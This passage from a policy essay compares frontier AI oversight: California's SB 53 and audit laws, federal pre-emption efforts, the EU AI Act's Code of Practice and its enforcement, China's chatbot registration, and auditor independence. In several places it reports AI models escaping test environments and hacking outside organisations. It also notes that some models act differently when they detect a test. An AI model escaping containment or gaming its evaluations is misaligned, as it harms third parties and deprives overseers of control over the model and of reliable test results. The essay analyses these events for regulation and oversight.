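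Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

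Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped. The company also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might need government help to put the strongest security measures in place.

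Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. Stelling and her colleagues had already criticised frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because they could let the whole industry lower its standards. In April 2025, OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's release.

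Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, and a promise that a company expects to break has little value. But the same argument applies to almost any expensive safety measure that a company adopts alone, so it is a good reason for a public authority to impose such measures on every developer at once, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

At most, SB 53 required Anthropic to publish its new Responsible Scaling Policy and a justification within 30 days, and the company published its explanation with the policy. Even that duty may not have applied, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore make modest commitments in its legally binding document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic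 risk would cover both documents, but openly changing a policy isn't a false statement.

### Can disclosure do the rest?

Supporters of these laws reply that a state needn't judge each framework itself if publication lets others do it. Courts can use the documents as evidence, business customers can choose a more careful supplier, and legislators can see where stricter rules are needed.

A California lawsuit may soon test whether courts will hold developers to their public safety promises. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety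 were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the business practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

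These remedies could cost far more than a $1 million fine, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. The case therefore supports the view that courts can require more than a framework does. But no court has yet ruled on the claims, and the state sued only after the incident.

Customers are in a weaker position, because they can't see the confidential assessments of internal use and may struggle to compare frameworks written in different terms. Research showing that chemical companies' self-regulation had achieved little drew on emissions figures for thousands of plants. No similar data exist yet for AI developers. From January 2027 California must publish yearly information on safety incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

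There is better evidence that disclosure helps legislators. SB 53's findings cite inconsistent voluntary reports as a reason for mandatory reporting, and Illinois has since gone further by requiring audits. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that even OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". A company may support stricter rules because it thinks they are needed, or because it would rather help write them than leave that to others.

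### Attempts to override the states

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop other states from following it. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

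The first federal attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws. His executive order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

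An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal pressure can still influence state legislatures. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State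 AI Laws* (2026).

Proposals in Congress have moved towards protecting stronger state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a different version that would set a national minimum, overriding weaker state laws but keeping more protective ones.

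The technology industry's main argument for federal pre-emption is that companies can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, made this case at a panel on 1 December and warned that inconsistent laws are especially expensive for small businesses. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on its own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

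The industry's argument about conflicting state laws is much weaker for frontier safety laws than for state AI laws in general. New York copied California's definitions and its list of framework topics, so one document could probably satisfy both. Small businesses are also unlikely to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the framework duty starts at $500 million in revenue. The argument would be stronger if many states passed conflicting versions.

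Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the same panel that a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states deal with matters such as fraud and children's safety. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

A national minimum would let states experiment, but someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but it is harder to compare a law with stronger audits to one that protects more whistleblowers.

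As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to her changes. She hasn't published the full text, and Trump could veto the bill if Congress passes it.

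## How do the European Union and China tie technical standards to market access?

Unlike California and New York, the European Union and China make market access depend on requirements set by the state. Both rely on technical standards that companies help to write. They differ mainly in timing. In the EU, a developer can usually release a general-purpose model without prior approval and answer to the authority later, whereas a Chinese company must clear a public chatbot with the authority before releasing it.

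### The EU's product rules

Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to write the technical details of products into law. They had to agree unanimously, so a single law could take years. In 1985 they adopted the "New Approach", under which laws set only the essential requirements, for example that a toy must not endanger a child's health, and private standards organisations write the specifications. The main ones are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, and ETSI, which deals with telecommunications.

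The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends these organisations a formal request. A committee of experts, many of them from industry, drafts the standard, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, meaning that anyone who follows it is taken to comply with the law unless the contrary is shown.

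Manufacturers don't have to use the standard, but one that prefers its own method must prove that the method satisfies the essential requirements. This is usually slower and more expensive, so most manufacturers use the standard. For many products, manufacturers check their own work, but for riskier ones a notified body must check it too, as TÜV Rheinland did for PIP's breast implants.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

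The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies this approach to AI. There were no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so the Act created a code of practice as a temporary substitute.

The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, and the Code supplies it.

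The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups contributed. After three drafts, the experts published the final text in July 2025, more than two months late. Developers commented on the drafts and had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised these workshops as privileged access. But the developers didn't control the text, unlike the members of the chemical industry's trade association, who controlled theirs.

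Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, covering at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer defines levels based largely on what a model can do and decides which are acceptable. It must then test the model, allow a margin for error and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time of release, explaining why it thinks the model is safe enough.

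The chapter also sets deadlines for developers' initial incident reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A developer that changes its framework must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, whereas California allows 30 days to publish one.

Developers still choose their own limits under the Code, a weakness it shares with the American state laws, but in the EU a public authority can reject their choice. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a model, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, even if the developer has followed its own framework. Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before using a framework, however, so the EU's approach is still looser than Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

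### Who signed, and what signing is worth

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. (A different code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories by August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but it doesn't deal with these safety duties.)

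A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and the Commission has formally judged the Code adequate for that purpose. Signing doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. None of this protects a signatory from a lawsuit by somebody its model has harmed.

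A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act. It has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta must do it for all of its duties. Such a company can expect more questions, because the AI Office has to understand each one's separate method.

The Code also seems to be shaping how officials read the law. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act itself requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but the more specific duty to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, comes from the Code. If courts accept Virkkunen's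 reading, a company that refused to sign the Code may still have to follow much of it. Meta could fairly object to that, although it would also be strange if a developer could avoid a widely accepted safety practice by not signing.

### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The AI Act's second form is closer to the traditional product model. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or controls a safety function in a lift. The law sets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and harmonised standards are supposed to explain how to meet them.

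In most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. For some biometric systems, the provider can do this only if it fully applies the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must bring in a notified body. A weak standard could therefore both set a low bar for these systems and remove the outside check.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their joint committee couldn't simply copy existing international standards, because many of those deal with risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people affected by the AI. Engineers are used to agreeing on how to measure the strength of a cable, but find it harder to agree on how much discrimination a recruitment tool may show before it violates somebody's rights.

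In October 2025, the two organisations tried to speed up the work by letting a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and letting some standards skip a final vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. This saved time but weakened the broad agreement that is supposed to make a private standard legitimate.

If the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce an inadequate text, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". These also bring a presumption of conformity, so a committee can't block the law indefinitely. But the Commission turned to the committee partly because it lacked the expertise to write the details itself, so this power is most useful as a threat.

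The EU responded to the delay in the standards mainly by postponing the rules. Its 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

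The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the same two dates. The final law uses fixed dates, which is better for co-regulation because companies on the drafting committee cannot delay their own legal duties by working slowly. However, the duties may now begin before the standards are ready, and careful companies would then have to comply without a presumption of conformity.

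The postponement can also leave systems exempt after the duties begin in December 2027. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers therefore have a reason to release systems before that date and then alter them as little as possible.

### What the AI Office can do

The Code applied for a year before anyone could punish a developer of general-purpose AI models for breaking the Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against these developers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office uses that power on the Commission's behalf.

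The Commission first requests information from the developer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, companies are legally required to answer, and if one doesn't, the Commission can send another request backed by a fine. It can also evaluate the model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

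The European Commission's power to evaluate models is much stronger than the voluntary access that US testers get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's source code and weights, and to the infrastructure it runs on. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing, which should make it harder for the company to prepare for the tests.

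In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power does not require developers to get a licence first. In the normal procedure for a fine, the developer sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond.

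| Breach of the AI Act | Maximum fine for a large company (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as supplying a system made to generate sexual images of people without their consent | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| General-purpose model duties, including duties to answer requests and give access | €15 million or 3% |
| Most high-risk duties, once they apply | €15 million or 3% |
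| Misleading a notified body or national authority | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose AI is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion, so skipping $20 million of testing could be unprofitable even if the Commission caught only a small share of offenders.

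The AI Office still has to recognise poor testing, which depends on its staff. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Office can also call on a panel of independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, and hire outside experts to evaluate a model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which would make it less dependent on what developers choose to show it.

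### Enforcement so far

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information".

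One group of letters asked about safety. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reported in October that, according to Virkkunen, these letters went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among those that received questions. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations. Another group of letters asked developers about copyright and training data. Euractiv reported more than 30 recipients, though Virkkunen later said there were about 20.

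The next round dealt with the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. ECO reported that the AI Office sent both companies specific questions on 6 November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the approach to October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the panel contributed questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether each one affected the EU and explain what they had changed since.

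Virkkunen's comments in ECO show how much the AI Office still relies on developers to tell it what has happened. Both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

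By early December, requests for information were still the only formal steps the Commission had announced against general-purpose developers under the Act. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. On 2 December, the day an AI Act ban on "nudification" systems took effect, the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps. But it made those requests under the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

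Starting with questions fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office is weak.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The summer's incidents expose a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in coverage of the investigation argue that this exemption puts the escapes outside the AI Office's authority (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

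A Commission official gave the opposing view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued separately that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

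The official's argument is sensible policy, but its legal basis is uncertain. A model that escapes from a test has not obviously been placed on the market, and a court might decide that only legislators can close the gap. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it helps a developer less if the model was already on sale when it escaped. Both companies also committed to assess risks during development when they signed a Code, but a voluntary commitment can't give the Commission powers it lacks under the Act.

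### Who writes Europe's standards?

Unlike most charities and trade unions, companies can afford to send experts to years of technical meetings. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the joint committee that writes the EU's AI standards, and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. These figures don't show that companies weakened any particular standard, but the committee's work isn't purely technical, because it has to decide what level of risk to people's rights is acceptable.

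The EU's Court of Justice considered industry influence on standards in a 2022 case about cigarettes. EU law measures tar and nicotine with methods from ISO, the international standards organisation. A Dutch youth foundation and others argued that the method understated what smokers inhale, because a smoker's fingers and lips cover small holes in the filter that stay open in the testing machine. They also objected that the tobacco industry had helped to write the standards. The court held that industry participation did not by itself make the law invalid. Critics of an AI standard would therefore need to show that its content fails to meet the AI Act's requirements, since industry involvement in writing it would not be enough.

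Another line of rulings has made harmonised standards more like public law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The stone was supposed to meet a European standard written by a private body. The EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it.

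The same judgment held that the presumption of conformity, which helped the stone to circulate freely in the EU, did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for purpose under a sales contract. An AI company that follows a harmonised standard could likewise be allowed to sell its system and still lose a lawsuit over it.

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Standards bodies sell their texts, often for more than €100 each, and use the income to pay for their work. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, requested free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, from the Commission, which refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. The court didn't say whether copyright can protect standards.

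The ruling should let a rejected job applicant or a small developer check what an AI standard requires without paying for it. It also threatens the sales revenue that funds drafting. ISO and its sister organisation IEC have challenged the Commission in court over free access to texts that contain their material. If standards bodies lose sales, they may depend more on the companies that take part, which could increase industry influence. Public funding would be better than charging people to read part of the law.

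### China's registration system

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. In practice this requirement covers most public chatbots. A company can't lawfully open such a service until officials accept its application, so registration works much like a licence.

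The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews its documents and tests the model before the national office decides. The application includes the company's own security assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it fully to the public until the end of August, after it received approval. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services. Apps that use a registered model go through a lighter local procedure.

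The technical standard comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It published a first version in February 2024 and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654, in April 2025, which took effect that November. The "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but companies use it for the assessment they submit to the CAC, so ignoring it would be risky. The EU's harmonised standards are also formally voluntary. However, meeting the Chinese standard doesn't give a company a legal presumption in its favour, and officials can still refuse its service.

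It is also far more specific than the EU's Code. Under the 2024 version, a company had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. The company also needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to pass. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

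These numbers make compliance easier to check, but they mostly measure content. The 2024 version listed 31 risks, from political subjects such as undermining the socialist system to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. It included an instruction for companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but no pass mark for any of these. A model could therefore meet every numerical target without anyone testing it for the main dangers in the EU's safety chapter.

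Companies take part in drafting through TC260, whose working groups include firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei alongside state research institutes. In 2016 the committee also admitted Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM. It publishes drafts for comment, and firms can influence what it treats as technically practical, but it works under the CAC's guidance and the state decides which content is unacceptable. Outsiders see too little of the committee's discussions to tell how often a company changes the result.

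The evidence of influence is clearer for the 2023 rules themselves. The first draft said generated content should be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. After companies and academics objected, the final rules asked providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, and exempted organisations that don't offer their services to the public.

Chinese officials keep a lot of discretion even with a numerical standard. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials tested models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba by asking them large numbers of questions, many of them politically sensitive. An employee at one AI company said it failed the first time for unclear reasons and had to ask its peers what to change, and that the process took months. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to please the regulator, but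 it may learn more about what officials dislike than about what makes a model safe.

The registration rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it, and it can probably publish the weights too. Chinese registration would therefore not have prevented an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

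## Who checks the developers, and who approves the checkers?

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it, because the company can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the findings. Enron's auditor and the credit rating agencies both worked under this pressure. The European Commission can send its own experts to examine a model, but American policy relies heavily on private auditors, usually chosen by the developers.

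### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions for a report to the state pollution board. In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different arrangement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

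The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory couldn't reward a favourable report. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the engineers'.

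Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement probably came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

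Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the board was most likely to punish. Honest reports therefore seem to have worked partly because they went to a regulator that could close a factory. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements.

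A government could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign an evaluator to each of them, and a second team would repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. This would work well for tests with a numerical result, such as how often a model completes a hacking task, but less well for deciding whether a company monitors its models adequately, because two honest auditors could disagree. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that doesn't arise when testing chimneys.

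### Regulatory markets

Gujarat's auditors had legal pollution limits to apply. Frontier AI has few such limits, so somebody has to design the tests as well as run them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to do this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield and Freedman now advocate independent verification organisations, which are a version of that proposal.

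In a regulatory market, the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses private regulators whose methods would achieve them. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Competition should then reward regulators that find a cheaper or faster way to reach the same level of safety.

Britain regulates lawyers in a similar way. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees several approved regulators, and a firm that handles house sales can sometimes choose between two of them.

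A developer that can choose its regulator may well choose the laxest. Suppose a strict regulator charges $5 million and has a 30% chance of finding a problem that would delay a release, at a cost to the developer of $100 million. A lax one charges $8 million but has only a 5% chance of finding the problem. The developer's expected cost is $35 million with the strict regulator and $13 million with the lax one, so it would choose the lax one despite the higher fee.

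Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would license only regulators that achieve the outcomes it sets, so the regulators would compete on price and method but not on strictness. Hadfield and Freedman also want several verifiers to compete to verify each type of claim.

How well this works depends on how often the government catches a lax regulator. If the lax regulator in the example earns an extra $3 million from each of ten developers, it gains $30 million. If its licence is worth $100 million in future profits, being lax is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 30%. A government needs capable technical staff to detect bad testing that often, though it would need fewer of them than if it ran every test itself.

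Outcomes are also a poor guide when disasters are rare, because strict and lax regulators may both have clean records for years. Repeating a sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would reveal more than waiting for an accident.

How governments pay private regulators matters too. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han built a mathematical model of a regulatory market. They warned against rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe developers. Developers would adapt to how hard the regulators were looking, and regulators would then have less reason to invest in better tests. They recommended that governments pay regulators by default and withhold payment from any that miss something they should have caught.

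### California's two audit laws

California considered creating something close to a regulatory market, but legislators removed the main parts before passing the bill. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors more generally. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the January version, lists the bill's source as Fathom, the organisation Freedman runs.

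According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, its developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, much as in the Ohio proposal. Later versions dropped this presumption and created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

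Legislators removed the commission on 24 August, along with provisions requiring the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change in a letter, where it also raised concerns about third-party audits in general.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for approving verifiers. An applicant must show that it is competent and submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, for example over misleading statements or poor cybersecurity.

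Developers have a say in these criteria, because the agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is sensible, since the agency needs their knowledge, but it also means the companies will help decide who is qualified to check them.

A verifier can accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report. But the developer can still hire a different verifier next time, and the central pool in Gujarat removed this kind of pressure.

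SB 813 also explicitly makes audits optional for anyone developing or operating an AI system in California. The state has left out two central elements of a regulatory market, because it doesn't set the outcomes that verifiers must achieve or require developers to choose a verifier.

The main incentive to commission an audit is its legal effect in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The law firm guide published by Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. This is much weaker than a presumption of reasonable care, and probably better for the public, because a court can still ask what the auditor tested. But an audit can also hurt a developer. If the auditor found a serious fault and the company released the model anyway,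 a victim's lawyer would want the report, so a cautious company might prefer not to commission one.

### Who may call themselves an AI auditor?

SB 813's approval scheme is voluntary, whereas AB 1405 requires anyone who carries out a "covered" AI audit to register. Covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer is following its SB 53 framework would probably count, but a test of how well a model can hack computers might not, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

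From 1 January 2029, nobody can sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the independence rules:

- An auditor can't take on a client if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest.
- It can't audit systems or controls that it designed or operated for the client.
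- It can't assign a person to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the client and had material responsibility for the matter under review.
- Individual auditors can't look for or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

The ban on auditors checking their own work would have stopped Arthur Andersen from auditing the Enron deals it had helped to shape. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but under the final law an auditor can apparently accept a job as soon as the work is finished. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer, where salaries are very high, may not want to antagonise it.

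Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them. This avoids duplication and should bring experienced firms into the market quickly. But accountants' professional rules developed mainly around financial records, and an accounting firm would need specialists to judge a developer's safeguards against biological misuse.

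The auditor gives its report to the client and must keep the supporting records for ten years. The state agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer a case to the attorney general. The law does not provide for routine repeat checks like Gujarat's, so the agency will depend heavily on complaints, including those from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

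Newsom soon brought the timetable forward. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The auditor register must open by 1 December 2027, more than a year before registration becomes compulsory. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by 16 November 2026.

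### Illinois and California's next step

Illinois has gone further than California on audits. Its SB 315 requires them annually from 2028, so frontier developers will have to pay for outside scrutiny even if they see no legal advantage in it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm briefing, singles out Illinois for its safety audits when describing the recent wave of state laws.

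California decides who can act as an auditor, and Illinois makes developers hire one. Because the largest developers operate nationally, the Illinois law could bring auditors that register in California their first steady customers. A compulsory audit can still be weak if the developer can choose the auditor, as Gujarat's factories could.

California may add its own duty. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. One was Hadfield, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Consulting the person who developed the theory makes sense, but her support for licensed verifiers isn't independent evidence that they would work.

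According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would restore much of what legislators removed from SB 813 in August.

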